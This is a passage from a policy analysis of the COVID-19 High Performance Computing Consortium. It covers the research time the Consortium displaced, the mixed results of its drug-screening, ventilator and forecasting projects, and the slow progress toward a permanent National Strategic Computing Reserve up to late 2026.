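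Computing time given to an emergency is unavailable for astronomy, climate science or engineering. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledges that the shift to pandemic research delayed other projects, and it worries about the effect on the country's long-term competitiveness. It does not estimate how many projects were delayed or for how long, which would be hard to calculate without a common record of use.

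The clearest evidence that COVID-19 work displaced other research comes from Texas. Stanzione told Frontera's users that the time used for COVID-19 was time "that we can't get back". Researchers had requested about three times the available capacity in the latest round, so many other scientists could have used that time. To compensate, the National Science Foundation and the computer maker Dell helped add 396 nodes to the original 8,008. The extra nodes would need about three years to make up for the 55 days of full-machine time that went to the pandemic.

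Summit's other users seem to have lost less. Its largest programme was promised 18.8 million node-hours for 2020 and received 22.5 million. The machine was busy for 90% of its available time, up from 78% the year before, which added over 5 million node-hours of use, more than twice the amount that went to COVID-19. Oak Ridge was reporting to the department that funds it and had good reason to present the year as a success, but its figures are specific and suggest that the emergency work fitted into capacity that had previously stood idle. Other scientists might have used some of that capacity without the pandemic.

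The operators did accept a drop in the share of Summit's time that went to very large jobs. The Department of Energy sets a target for these jobs because it wants Summit to do work that smaller machines cannot handle. Most COVID-19 jobs used less than a fifth of the nodes. In one of the main programmes, the share of time going to very large jobs fell from 53% to 32%, which Abraham and colleagues attribute partly to the pandemic. Summit still met its overall target. A machine with a smaller margin might have missed it, and its managers would then have had to explain why.

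Extra hardware came too late for the first months of the emergency. Congress's pandemic relief money paid for 54 additional Summit nodes with larger memories, which went into service on 1 July 2020. Frontera's expansion opened to users in January 2021. The chip maker AMD donated ten nodes for pandemic research in Stuttgart, due for delivery in early 2021. Added hardware like this can make up for the time other users gave up or prepare for the next crisis, but in the first weeks the computing had to come from existing machines.

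Staff time, which the Consortium did not pay for, is even harder to measure. Brase and colleagues thank people at the member organisations for "countless hours", as well as the outside scientists who reviewed proposals. Their employers presumably still paid most of these people, but they had to fit the new work around their existing jobs or leave some of those jobs undone. The National Science and Technology Council says the improvised arrangement significantly affected their workloads.

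Some of this work had little to do with supercomputers. To support epidemic forecasting, Stanzione's staff rewrote poor MATLAB programs, cleaned up data, built websites and made graphs. NERSC helped a team from the Department of Health and Human Services simulate the entire US population on a machine with a terabyte of memory, because the model would not fit in an ordinary node's memory. Both groups needed skilled staff as much as processors, and those staff were already supporting other researchers.

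## What did the research achieve, and did it change the pandemic?

The Consortium's projects produced a lot of research, but little of it reached patients or public officials while the pandemic was at its worst. By the end of 2021, researchers had released more than 70 papers, datasets and other products, according to Brase and colleagues. None of the ten projects that the founders highlighted is known to have led to a newly approved treatment. The most practical results were county forecasts on a Californian government website and an application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a device that let two patients share a ventilator.

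### The range of the work

The projects ranged from the structure of the virus to the supply of medical equipment. Harel Weinstein's group at Weill Cornell Medical College simulated how the virus interacts with cell membranes. Som Dutta at Utah State University simulated how virus-laden droplets drift through classrooms, which was useful for planning school reopenings. Two NASA scientists told Nextgov that they were looking for genetic features that might predict which patients would become severely ill.

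Researchers in basic science and drug development applied quickly because they already used supercomputers. More groups working on patient care applied later, as they assembled large datasets and developed methods that needed the computing power.

Seventy products is a modest total for more than 115 projects. One team, led by Guowei Wei at Michigan State University, had ten papers accepted, so several dozen projects must have had nothing on the list. Some had probably not finished, and others may have failed to report their results. The number of papers is also a poor guide to their practical value. A somewhat better guide is how many projects planned to take their results into experiments, clinics or policy, which was 27 of the 78 approved by July 2020. Brase and colleagues do not report how many of those plans succeeded.

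### How a computer searches for a drug

Many of the drug projects used virtual screening, in which a computer predicts which molecules will bind to one of the virus's proteins. A common target was the main protease, an enzyme that cuts the virus's long protein chains into working parts. The virus cannot multiply without this enzyme, so a molecule that binds to its cutting site could stop an infection.

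Jeremy Smith's team at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee ran one of the largest screens, which *SARS-CoV2 billion-compound docking* (Rogers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The team started with the three-dimensional structures of five viral proteins, most of them from X-ray measurements of crystals. Proteins change shape, so a single structure can be misleading, and the team used two for the main protease. In earlier work on Summit, it had simulated the proteins' movements at several temperatures to obtain a range of shapes, a method that *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for COVID-19 De Novo Drug Design* outlines.

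The team next took 1.4 billion molecules from the catalogue of Enamine, a Ukrainian company that makes compounds to order, so that chemists could obtain any that looked promising. A docking program then tried to fit each molecule into a pocket on each protein. It kept the protein rigid, let the molecule bend, and produced 20 possible positions, each with an estimate of how tightly the molecule would bind. The team rescored the best positions with two machine-learning models and drew up lists of roughly 10,000 leading candidates for each structure.

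Docking is fast because it leaves out most of the physics. Slower methods simulate the movement of every atom in the protein and the molecule, and estimate binding strength much more accurately. Al Saadi, Alfe and colleagues (2020), in *IMPECCABLE*, give the approximate computing time for the stages of a screening system they ran for the Department of Energy. The last column of the table uses these figures to estimate how long each stage would take for a library of one billion molecules if a team had all of Summit to itself.

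| Method | Node-hours per molecule | Time on all of Summit for one billion molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Docking | 0.0001 | about 1 day |
| Shorter simulations of binding | about 10 | about 250 years |
| Longer simulations of binding | about 100 | about 2,500 years |

Research teams therefore dock every molecule and use the methods that need more computing only on the best candidates. Running the longer simulations on 1,000 candidates takes about as much computing as docking all one billion molecules. Al Saadi and colleagues also added a first stage that needs less computing than docking, in which a neural network predicts each molecule's docking score from a two-dimensional image.

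Chemists still have to make or buy the most promising molecules and test them, first on the isolated protein, then on infected cells, then in animals and finally in people.

### Why most of the hits fail

The first difficulty is that docking scores are often wrong. Rogers and colleagues cite a comparison in which AutoDock, the family of programs they used, found roughly the right position for only 40% of 193 molecules whose true position on the main protease was known. It ranked that position first in three-quarters of those cases, or about 30% of the total. The team's own version, from June 2020, did poorly in a similar test on 426 molecules, with a typical error of 6.6 ångströms, several times the length of a chemical bond.

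The size of the library makes scoring errors more serious. Suppose that 10,000 molecules in a library of one billion bind to the target. A scoring method that kept 90% of these and wrongly kept one in a thousand of the rest would pass 9,000 real binders and about a million false ones. Fewer than 1% of the molecules on the shortlist would bind. A faster computer could search a larger library, but the proportion would stay the same unless the scoring improved.

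Laboratory results for the main protease were similar to this invented example. Another research group tested 1,148 compounds that came from several large virtual screens or resembled earlier hits. Rogers and colleagues count 13 genuine hits among them, or 1.1%. That is about ten times the rate they would expect from testing molecules at random, but well below the median of 13% in an older review of virtual screening.

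Binding to the protein is also only the first requirement for a drug. *Pandemic drugs at pandemic speed* (Bhati, Wan and colleagues, 2021) points out that a promising molecule must also dissolve in water, pass through cell membranes and avoid poisoning the patient. Docking predicts none of these properties. Many teams screened existing drugs first because those had already passed safety tests, but a safe drug can still be useless against a new disease. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, blocked the virus in laboratory cells but failed in large trials on hospital patients.

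Experiments on the compounds predicted by Smith's project found several new inhibitors of viral proteins and three approved drugs that stopped live coronavirus from infecting cells. Brase and colleagues wrote in March 2022 that two of the compounds were in clinical trials, but they named neither the compounds nor the trials, so the outcome is hard to trace. Bhati and colleagues, who were enthusiastic about computational methods, complained in 2021 of a "disappointing lack" of candidate antivirals. They counted only two repurposed drugs, remdesivir and baricitinib, with emergency authorisation in the United States.

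Virtual screening has worked elsewhere. Okabe, Carney and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovery of Highly Potent Noncovalent Inhibitors of SARS-CoV‑2 Main Protease* that the drug company Takeda and the software company Schrödinger found a starting compound this way and developed it into very potent inhibitors. The Japanese company Shionogi also used a virtual screen to begin the search that led to ensitrelvir, a COVID-19 drug now approved in Japan. Both projects had chemists ready to test the predictions and rework the molecules, which probably mattered more than the number of molecules screened.

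### The COVID Moonshot

The COVID Moonshot, an open project to design a cheap, patent-free pill against the virus's main protease, had this connection between computing and chemistry from the start. Boby, Fearon and colleagues (2023), in *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors*, trace it to an experiment in Britain that soaked 1,495 crystals of the enzyme in small chemical fragments and found 78 fragments that stuck to it. Scientists posted the results on 18 March 2020, and the start-up PostEra opened a website where anyone could propose ways to build the fragments into a drug. The site received more than 2,000 proposals in the first week and eventually more than 18,000.

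The Moonshot needed computers to decide which designs to make. PostEra's software predicted how hard each molecule would be to synthesise. A second set of calculations estimated how tightly each design would bind, using about 80 GPU-hours per compound. At that rate, 20,000 designs would need 1.6 million GPU-hours, about three times what an average COVID-19 project received on Summit. The researchers got this computing from Folding@home, a network of volunteers who lend their home computers to science.

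Chemists made the final choices and had more than 2,400 compounds synthesised. An early design halved the enzyme's activity at a concentration of 23.7 micromoles per litre. A later one did so at 0.36, making it about 65 times as potent. The calculations were more reliable for some chemical changes than for others, but they identified one of the changes that led to the final lead compound.

The Consortium's part in this was to give PostEra time on Amazon's cloud. Aaron Morris, who led that project, used machine learning to design new molecules and recipes for making them. Morris, McCorkindale and colleagues reported in *Discovery of SARS-CoV-2 main protease inhibitors* (2021) that some of these molecules were active against live virus. Brase and colleagues credit the wider effort with over 300 laboratory results on crowdsourced designs, 20 of which were potent against the enzyme. The Consortium's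 contribution was useful, but the wider effort had many other sources of help.

The lead compound then turned out to have problems that docking cannot predict. *Open-science discovery of DNDI-6510, a compound that addresses genotoxic and metabolic liabilities* (Griffen, Fearon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the body could break the compound down into substances that damage DNA. Chemists removed this danger by closing part of the molecule into a ring, and they also made it much more stable in the liver. The improved version, DNDI-6510, reduced the amount of virus in the lungs of mice engineered to have human liver enzymes.

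The compound failed in the next round of tests. At high doses, it made the animals produce more of the enzymes that destroyed it. Its level in their blood never rose high enough for a proper safety study, so the researchers dropped it. As recently as November 2023, the project's leaders had told Fierce Biotech that they expected to start a human trial in 2025.

The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) had taken over development of the Moonshot's compounds, with $10 million from the Wellcome Trust. In September 2025, DNDi and its partners chose a backup, ASAP-0017445, as their new candidate. DNDi reported in March 2026 that the compound had passed its first toxicology studies but still needed formal safety tests and manufacturing work before it could be given to people. The compound also acts against the virus that causes MERS, so it may be most valuable in a future outbreak.

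The Moonshot has already helped one drug reach patients, though its computing had little to do with it. Shionogi relied partly on the project's published crystal structures when it developed ensitrelvir. Those structures came from X-ray experiments, and anyone could download them freely. Sharing the data openly seems to have helped more than the computing did.

### A ventilator for two

Hospitals in early 2020 feared running out of ventilators. Two patients could share one machine, but this was dangerous because both received air at the same pressure. A patient with stiff lungs could get too little air and the other too much. Muath Bishawi, of Duke University's surgery department, thought of adding a resistor to restrict the flow to one patient, according to the university's *Sophisticated Modeling Boosts Split Ventilators to Emergency FDA Review*. Doctors would then need to know which resistor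 to use for each pair of patients.

Amanda Randles's group answered that question by simulating the air flow in advance. Bishawi, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Ventilator Splitting During COVID-19 Pandemic Using 3D Printed Devices*, checked the model against measurements from real ventilators attached to artificial lungs. They then ran the calculations for more than 200 million combinations of patients, resistors and settings and put the results in a mobile app. Bishawi, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Patient- and Ventilator-Specific Modeling to Drive the Use and Development*, reported that the work used 800,000 compute hours in three days. This was a good use of surge compute because the team had a clear question, needed a large calculation only once and could give doctors the answer in a usable form.

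The team applied to the FDA for emergency authorisation. Brase and colleagues, writing almost two years later, mention the application but no decision. Other groups had meanwhile solved the problem in different ways. The University of Michigan's splitter, which its inventors tested on two animals with very different needs, received authorisation in April 2020, according to Michigan Medicine's *Personalized Device Could Support Multiple COVID-19 Patients From Single Ventilator*. That was about three months before Gil reported that the Duke team had submitted its results. BioWorld reported another authorisation, for a device developed with Yale New Haven Hospital.

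Few patients seem to have needed any of these devices. The clinical reports in *Computational simulation to assess patient safety of uncompensated COVID-19 two-patient ventilator sharing* include three pairs of patients in New York who shared ventilators for two days, and two other pairs who did so for an hour. The FDA later advised hospitals, in *Using Ventilator Splitters During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, to consider less invasive breathing support before using an authorised splitter. The Duke simulations may have been excellent preparation for a shortage that was much less severe than doctors had feared.

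### Forecasts, variants and drug pairs

The project with the clearest route to officials was a model of the epidemic in California's counties. John Davis's team at the University of California San Diego ran it at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The model predicted how many hospital and intensive care beds each county would need, and deaths by age group. The California Department of Public Health put the model on its public forecasting website, where local health officers could consult it.

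Publication by a state agency is strong evidence that officials found the model credible, but it does not show that a county opened a ward, moved staff or changed a rule because of it. Brase and colleagues describe no such decision, and a health officer would normally have looked at several forecasts along with the latest hospital figures.

Wei's team used IBM's computers to study how mutations might affect tests, vaccines and treatments. By early 2022, it had ten papers accepted and two more under review. Some of its predictions were good. In 2020, the team named five positions on the spike protein where mutations were likely to make the virus more infectious. The Alpha variant had a mutation at one of these positions, and Delta at another.

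It is less clear that anyone acted on the predictions. Health agencies could have used them to decide which new variants to watch. The updated vaccines of autumn 2022 targeted Omicron strains that were already circulating. A manufacturer would need great confidence in a forecast before making millions of doses against a variant that did not yet exist.

Jennifer Diaz's project at Mount Sinai in New York looked for pairs of existing drugs that might work better together. A set of 1,000 drugs can form almost 500,000 pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory. Her team used data on how drugs change gene activity to make 35 billion predictions on Summit, which pointed to about ten promising pairs. Laboratory tests were under way when Brase and colleagues wrote their account, which gives no results. Even a pair that worked in cells would have been far from a treatment, since doctors would also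 need to know that the two drugs were safe together.

### What would have happened anyway

Some of this research depended little on the Consortium. Smith's group began screening drugs on Summit before the Consortium existed. The extra time on Google's cloud probably made its later screen larger, but the group could have continued without that time.

The Department of Energy also ran a programme called the National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory, using pandemic relief money from Congress. Al Saadi and colleagues built their screening system for this programme. Other scientists working for it released descriptions of 4.2 billion molecules in June 2020 for use in training AI models. In *Targeting SARS-CoV-2 with AI- and HPC-enabled Lead Generation*, Babuji, Blaiszik and colleagues (2020) credit the programme with the funding, but they also thank the operators of Frontera and a machine in San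 Diego, whose owners both belonged to the Consortium. Because researchers could get access to the same computers in several ways, it is easy to credit the Consortium with results that came from elsewhere.

Folding@home, a volunteer computing network, assembled even more computing power than the Consortium with almost none of the same kind of organisation. It grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, estimate that its speed peaked at 1,010 petaflops, compared with about 600 for the whole Consortium. Its simulations showed how the spike protein opens and revealed more than 50 hidden pockets on viral proteins that drugs might target. However, home computers can only do work that divides into many small, independent pieces, and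 they could not have handled confidential data.

The Consortium made the most difference to people who did not already have a supercomputer or a budget for cloud computing. The two NASA scientists said they probably could not have done their detailed genetic analysis without it. The Duke project is another likely but less certain example. Duke University's *‘All Hands on Deck’* describes a team of about two dozen people from the university and Microsoft's AI for Health programme, which Microsoft was already setting up when the Consortium began. Microsoft might have helped Duke anyway, in which case the Consortium's contribution was to introduce them sooner.

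### What saved the most lives

Vaccines prevented more deaths than any other medical measure, and the main ones were designed before the Consortium could have helped. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, six days before President Trump announced the Consortium. The design drew on years of research into earlier coronaviruses. The remaining work was testing the vaccines on tens of thousands of people and manufacturing them in huge quantities, and supercomputers could do little to speed up either task. Later simulations of the spike protein helped scientists understand why some variants spread faster or partly escaped the vaccines.

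Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, was the first drug shown to reduce deaths from COVID-19. In June 2020, a large trial in British hospitals found that it cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. It works by calming the immune system, so a search for molecules that bind to the virus would not have found it. The researchers needed thousands of patients, a simple way to assign treatments at random and a reliable record of who died, but an ordinary computer could have handled the statistics.

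Paxlovid is the closest of the three to the Consortium's work, because its active ingredient, nirmatrelvir, blocks the main protease. In Pfizer's main trial, it reduced hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90% among unvaccinated people at high risk. Pfizer's chemists started from compounds the company had developed against the first SARS virus in the early 2000s. They used computers, as drug designers generally do, but there is no sign that they used the Consortium. The Consortium supported only open research, so they could hardly have used it for an unpatented compound.

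Pooled computing therefore contributed nothing essential to any of the three. Most pandemic research would fail this standard, but it is a fair one to apply because the Consortium's supporters often described it as part of a race for treatments and vaccines. Clinical trials, earlier research and manufacturing all mattered more than additional computing power.

### The founders' explanation

Brase and colleagues write that the projects contributed significantly to understanding the virus, but that their "direct and near-term impact on the course of the pandemic has been mixed". The projects closest to patients, which could have helped soonest, were the least successful. The admission of mixed impact is somewhat more credible because Brase and colleagues were arguing for a permanent version of the partnership.

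They offer three explanations but don't say how much each mattered. The first is that clinical groups had less experience with supercomputers, which also counted against them when reviewers judged their proposals.

The second is that patient data were hard to get and came with restrictions on their use. Epidemic modellers who met in Chicago in May 2023 said that hospitals would rename the columns in their spreadsheets from one week to the next, which broke the software that read them (Stevens, Ozik and colleagues, 2023, *NSF RESUME HPC Workshop*). Legal restrictions on sharing data also caused long waits before modelling could begin, which a larger computer would not have shortened. Not all of these modellers were in the Consortium, which suggests that the difficulty was general.

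The third explanation is that the projects had few ties to the people fighting the disease, including the health and emergency agencies that the founders wished they had involved earlier. The National Institutes of Health could have connected drug predictions with laboratories and clinical trials. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency knew which decisions states and hospitals were about to make. Instead, researchers proposed their own questions and had to look for people who wanted the results afterward.

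This third problem was probably the most serious, because better connections would also have eased the other two. An agency that needs a forecast has a reason to release the data and pay for technical help. The experience of the four modellers on the opening panel in Chicago supports this view. All four had helped to build systems that health officials used during the pandemic, despite their trouble with data and software. Some later concluded that their models had been more complex than necessary, so more computing would not have made the models more useful.

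The Consortium later tried to redirect its research by inviting proposals on a few specific subjects, including patients' responses to the virus, vaccine trials, drug combinations, mutations and epidemic models. But by then the first vaccines and treatments were in use or close to it, and the number of new proposals had fallen sharply.

A government AI body would have an advantage over most of the Consortium's users, because the people running the tests could also advise ministers. It could still have trouble obtaining data. For example, if an AI agent caused damage while running on a company's computers, the company would hold the best records of what happened, and more GPUs would not help investigators get them.

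### Does basic science pay off later?

Defenders of the Consortium can reply that two years is too short to judge basic research. Bhati and colleagues put the normal time to develop a drug at about ten years. Research on the first SARS virus also supports the argument. It established the main protease as a target long before anyone needed Paxlovid, but a critic in 2005 might have called it a failure because the outbreak had ended.

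Some evidence suggests that the pandemic projects are beginning to help in this way. Other groups have developed two more families of compounds from the Moonshot. The Moonshot's backup candidate is active against several coronaviruses, so a partly tested drug could be available when a future outbreak begins. Docking software has also improved. When Rogers and colleagues repeated their test with newer programs, the typical error fell from 6.6 ångströms to between 2.1 and 3. They attribute this progress to the wider search for COVID-19 drugs, and they advise other scientists not to use their 2020 version for new work.

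That advice also weakens the case for the largest screens. The team's 1.4 billion docked molecules are still useful for comparing methods and training AI models, but many of the individual predictions are out of date, and a similar screen with today's software would give better results. Waiting for a better method is often sensible when there is no deadline, but in an emergency researchers may have to use the tools available.

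The Moonshot's history is mixed evidence too. Six years after it began, its best compound had not entered a human trial. This is not unusually slow for a new drug, and the project had much less money than a large company, but the pandemic's most urgent phase ended long before the research could produce a pill. Possible later benefits are a good reason to fund such research steadily between emergencies, but a weaker reason to interrupt other scientists' work in the first weeks of a crisis, unless the results are likely to arrive in time.

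### The missing comparison

Nobody can say how much the Consortium sped up the research, because there was no comparison group. The founders can point to successful projects that used its computers, but they cannot show what the same teams would have done with a university cluster, commercial cloud credits or an ordinary application to XSEDE a few weeks later. Statements from grateful users are some help, but those users are likely to favor the Consortium because it gave them a large amount of computing time.

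Ellingson and Pallez (2025), in *Result-Scalability*, argue that this is a general weakness of supercomputing. People in the field usually measure how fast a machine runs or how large a problem it can handle, but seldom check whether the larger calculation gave society a better answer. They mention the European weather centre, whose computers became roughly 1,000 times faster between 2010 and 2024, while the range of its reliable forecasts grew from about 6.5 days to 7. The extra half day may matter a great deal to someone in the path of a storm, but it is a much smaller improvement than the increase in speed alone would suggest.

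One proposed test for drug discovery is to compare the success rates of compounds that scientists chose with and without the additional calculations. The Consortium could have done something similar by having a laboratory test a sample of highly ranked molecules alongside a sample picked by experienced chemists, without telling the technicians which was which. The test would have cost little compared with the computing, and it would have shown within months whether the large screens were worth continuing.

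The organisers could also have followed the teams they turned away. They rejected more than 80 proposals, and some of those teams presumably found computers elsewhere. Comparing the weakest accepted projects with the strongest rejected ones would have given a rough estimate of what the free computing time added. The two groups would have been fairly similar, although the reviewers had judged the accepted projects to be better.

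Even a well-designed comparison would leave some questions open. Without a common record of computer use, nobody can weigh the benefits against the computer time used. Nobody can know what the displaced research in other fields would have found, either. A forecast can also be valuable simply because it reassures an official that a difficult decision was right, and a comparison would miss that benefit because the decision would be the same without the forecast.

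## What became of the plan for a permanent reserve?

By late 2026, the United States had a plan for a permanent successor to the Consortium, called the National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR), and a small pilot office to develop it. There was no public sign that the reserve had its own budget, machines or contracts with computer owners. The government published the plan in October 2021. Over the next five years, officials held one exercise and one large workshop but did not settle which emergencies the reserve was for.

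### A short consultation

The Consortium's leaders were already asking for a successor in the spring of 2021, while researchers were still submitting proposals. In *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, published in Scientific American, they compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of oil, though they called their ideas "still embryonic". The comparison is only partly right, because oil can be stored for years while unused computing time is lost. A computing reserve therefore has to consist mostly of rights to use machines that normally do other work.

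The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy, chose closer models for its blueprint. One was the Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews can help the military in wartime. Another was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a similar arrangement for aircraft.

The White House science office had asked for public comments from 22 December 2020 to 16 January 2021, a period of less than four weeks that included Christmas and the New Year. It received seven replies. One came from the Consortium's executive committee and three from Consortium members: Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lawrence Livermore and Rensselaer. The others came from a little-known company called Immortal Machines, an individual named Jacob Barhak, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks and essential services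 from attack. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sent no replies of their own, and neither did any health agency.

CISA was the only respondent whose regular work is handling emergencies. Its advice was mostly about how to reach people, and it suggested using its own templates for contacting organisations during an incident and the councils through which it already deals with different industries. The council's summary includes no request from CISA for computing time.

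Hewlett Packard Enterprise made the toughest suggestion, that members should not be able to refuse once the reserve had identified a need for their machines. The Consortium had worked without that obligation. The company also warned that a crisis might put some of the reserve's own computers out of action. That could easily happen in a large cyberattack.

### How the reserve was supposed to work

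The council's blueprint describes a coalition of government agencies, universities, companies and non-profit organisations that would supply computers, software, data and specialists. Its users would come from the broad research community, as the Consortium's had. They would submit proposals explaining how ready they were, how their work might affect the crisis and what resources they needed.

A programme office would run the reserve. Between emergencies, it would recruit members, negotiate agreements with them and keep a system ready for handling proposals. It would also hold at least one exercise a year, so that computing centre staff could get to know epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and emergency managers before they had to work together.

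The office would also agree criteria in advance for switching the reserve on and off. If a large chemical spill met the criteria, the office would start the approval process, invite proposals and match the accepted ones to machines. In an unforeseen emergency, the office could ask the bodies overseeing the reserve to activate it anyway. Afterwards, the office would manage the machines' return to normal work and record what had gone wrong. It would also collect figures on computer use, which the Consortium had failed to do.

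A separate federal body would oversee the office, approve its policies and make sure it obeyed privacy and security laws. An advisory board of members and users would review its work from time to time.

The council wanted the reserve to support more than open research. It called the Consortium's model "inadequate for many of the most important NSCR use cases", and gave cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure, homeland security and defence as examples. Supporting such work would have been the most useful change for an AI testing office, whose emergency work would often be secret.

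But the council's rules for users did not fit this aim, because every proposal would still have to include a plan for releasing the project's data and code to the public. A team studying an unrepaired security flaw could hardly promise that, and the blueprint contains no exception. The council seems to have copied the rule from the Consortium without adapting it to the new uses.

### Why spare capacity costs more than the office

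The council estimated that the programme office would cost $2 million a year. A shared software platform, which would let users run programs across the members' machines, would cost another $2 million. Extra computing capacity would cost 20% of what an agency spends on computing each year.

For an agency that spends $500 million a year on computing, the extra capacity would cost $100 million, which is 25 times the $4 million combined cost of the office and platform. The extra capacity would cost as little as $4 million only if the participating agencies together spent just $20 million a year on computing.

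Suppose an agency expanded a machine from 100 units of capacity to 120, all of it open to ordinary users between emergencies. An emergency that needed 20 units would leave ordinary users with the 100 they had before the expansion. But the council expected providers to commit "a much larger fraction" than the added capacity. If the emergency took 60 units, the expansion would only reduce the disruption, leaving ordinary users with 60 units instead of the 40 they would have had on the original machine.

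The council based the 20% figure on experience with "similar models at agencies" but did not name the agencies. As a rough check, COVID-19 research took about 5% of Summit's time in 2020, so an extra 20% would have covered it four times over. It would not have been enough on Frontera, where this research took about 30% of the machine's time for six months.

Federal budgets give an idea of the national cost. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts federal spending on large computing systems and their software at about $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2025. Twenty per cent of that is roughly $380 million, including $154 million for the Department of Energy. The true cost would be lower, because the total includes software and not every agency would need to join. Even so, a single year of the extra capacity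 might cost as much as running the office and platform for decades.

This may help explain why the plan advanced so slowly. The office is cheap, but it can do little in an emergency without capacity, and agencies would have to pay for that capacity with money they could use for other things. As next steps, the council proposed an interagency group to study the details, events to discuss particular emergencies, and contacts with other reserves. Its list did not include asking Congress for funds.

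### The exercise of August 2024

The reserve had a pilot programme office by the summer of 2024. It worked with the coordinating office of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. The NITRD office paid for a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through how they would respond to an imaginary crisis. Cohen and Patel's institute, which advises the White House on science policy, ran the exercise in Washington on 21 August (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*).

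The 20 participants came from 14 organisations, mostly federal agencies and national laboratories, along with two universities. The agencies included the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the National Institutes of Health, which had both been missing from the Consortium's early work. No company took part, because the organisers had decided to start with government bodies that own computers. CISA was also absent.

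The morning's scenario was a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay. In the afternoon, participants dealt with an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, first one week and then six months afterwards. Neither scenario involved AI. The organisers wanted one human-caused disaster and one natural one, both of which would require research with large computers.

For each disaster, participants moved between four charts and added notes about the resources their agencies could offer, who would need them, how to choose between requests, and what legal powers their agencies had or lacked. They then answered questions alone and discussed their answers with a partner and then as a group. At the end, they wrote down steps that would take them about 15% of the way to a solution. Nobody tried to open an account or run a program on another agency's machine, so the exercise could reveal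 disagreements and missing permissions but could not measure how fast the reserve would be.

The participants could not agree on how serious an emergency had to be to activate the reserve. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in progress, and nobody wanted to activate it for all of them, but waiting for another event as bad as COVID-19 also seemed wrong. Someone wrote on the charts to ask who would set the threshold and who would decide when to activate the reserve. Under the blueprint, the programme office was supposed to set the criteria, but three years later it evidently still had not.

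The group also discussed whether the reserve should support research or operations. Scientists researching how volcanic ash would affect the world's climate can take weeks, while an emergency manager planning evacuation routes may need an answer within hours. The planners had intended the reserve for research, though participants saw that it could sometimes help with operations. An AI testing office would face the same difficulty, since an urgent test of a dangerous model is closer to an operational task than to research.

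NITRD (2025) gave a more positive summary in its January newsletter, listing as a finding that the reserve "can work across crises of different scales and functions". But Cohen and Patel had reported that it could play many different roles and that someone still had to choose among them.

### The problem of legal authority

The clearest finding was that agencies might not have the legal authority to help. Participants thought that technical problems, such as making different agencies' computers work together, could be solved fairly quickly with enough effort. But getting permission for an agency to join the reserve, or to share its resources with another agency, could take months and might even require a new law or an order from the president.

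The notes on the charts give examples. NASA would need emergency authority to let people who were not already in its systems use its computers. The National Institutes of Health would need it to give outsiders access to restricted data. Only the Defense Department's own users with security clearances could run programs on its supercomputers. According to other notes, computing centres should change their governing documents to make clear that emergency work was part of their mission, and agencies needed the power to move urgent jobs ahead of others. The National Science Foundation's position was easier because it pays for computers at universities but does not own them.

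Agencies can solve some of these problems with written agreements, but participants said that these also take a long time. They disagreed about whether agencies should sign with each other or with the reserve. Ten agencies would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, but only ten if each signed with the reserve. Signing with the reserve looks simpler, although the reserve would first need the legal standing to sign.

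Federal agencies lent their computers within days in March 2020, most likely because giving university scientists time for open research was close to the agencies' normal work. A reserve that handled private data, or let one agency's staff use another's machines for operations, would go beyond that.

The exercise was small, and only six participants completed the advance questionnaire about their agencies' powers and resources. The evidence on legal authority is still fairly strong, because it came from the organisations that own or fund the machines. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal difficulties, except perhaps to avoid sharing the machines.

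Cohen and Patel recommended regular exercises with more detailed scenarios, and wanted companies, universities and emergency workers to join the discussions. They also suggested work for the reserve between crises, such as keeping lists of available computers, data, contacts and existing agreements. This work would deal directly with the legal problems participants had described, and a small office could do it without buying machines.

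### The DECIDE workshop

Companies did join the next event, a two-day workshop called DECIDE that NITRD, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation hosted in Virginia in March 2025. The *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025), published by the SCI Institute, a computing institute at the University of Utah, lists participants from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Several participants had helped to create or run the Consortium, among them Michael Rosenfield of IBM, John Towns of XSEDE, Dan Stanzione of the Texas computing centre and Manish Parashar, who had since moved from the National Science Foundation to Utah.

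The participants concluded that there was a "clear need to create and establish the NSCR", which confirms that it did not yet exist in working form. They recommended exercises twice a year, with permanent teams to prepare them and several months of analysis after each one. They also wanted a new organisation, possibly a consortium or research centre, to coordinate the work. Its first task would be to define how the reserve should be governed, which the blueprint had outlined in 2021.

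Most of the workshop was about research on decision-making. Speakers discussed how to combine computer models, how to explain uncertain forecasts to officials and how to choose a sensible policy when nobody can predict the future. Some of the Consortium's epidemic modellers would have recognised these problems, but solving them would not give the reserve any computers or the legal power to use them. The SCI Institute's *DECIDE* (2025), a briefing for participants, acknowledges that obtaining data is important but puts data-sharing agreements, one of the main obstacles, outside the scope of the event.

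The briefing lists four kinds of emergency that the reserve could help with: natural disasters, broken supply chains, pandemics and power grid failures. It describes AI as a tool for analysing data and helping people make decisions. The workshop report adds cyberattacks and suggests that AI could give early warning of a crisis. It does not cover emergencies caused by AI systems.

### What existed by late 2026

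According to its website, which NITRD runs, the pilot office's job is "to envision a pathway for rapid access to advanced computing capabilities". The site lists the exercise and the DECIDE workshop as the office's activities, and nothing after March 2025. The listed member agencies include the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, but not FEMA, CISA or the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

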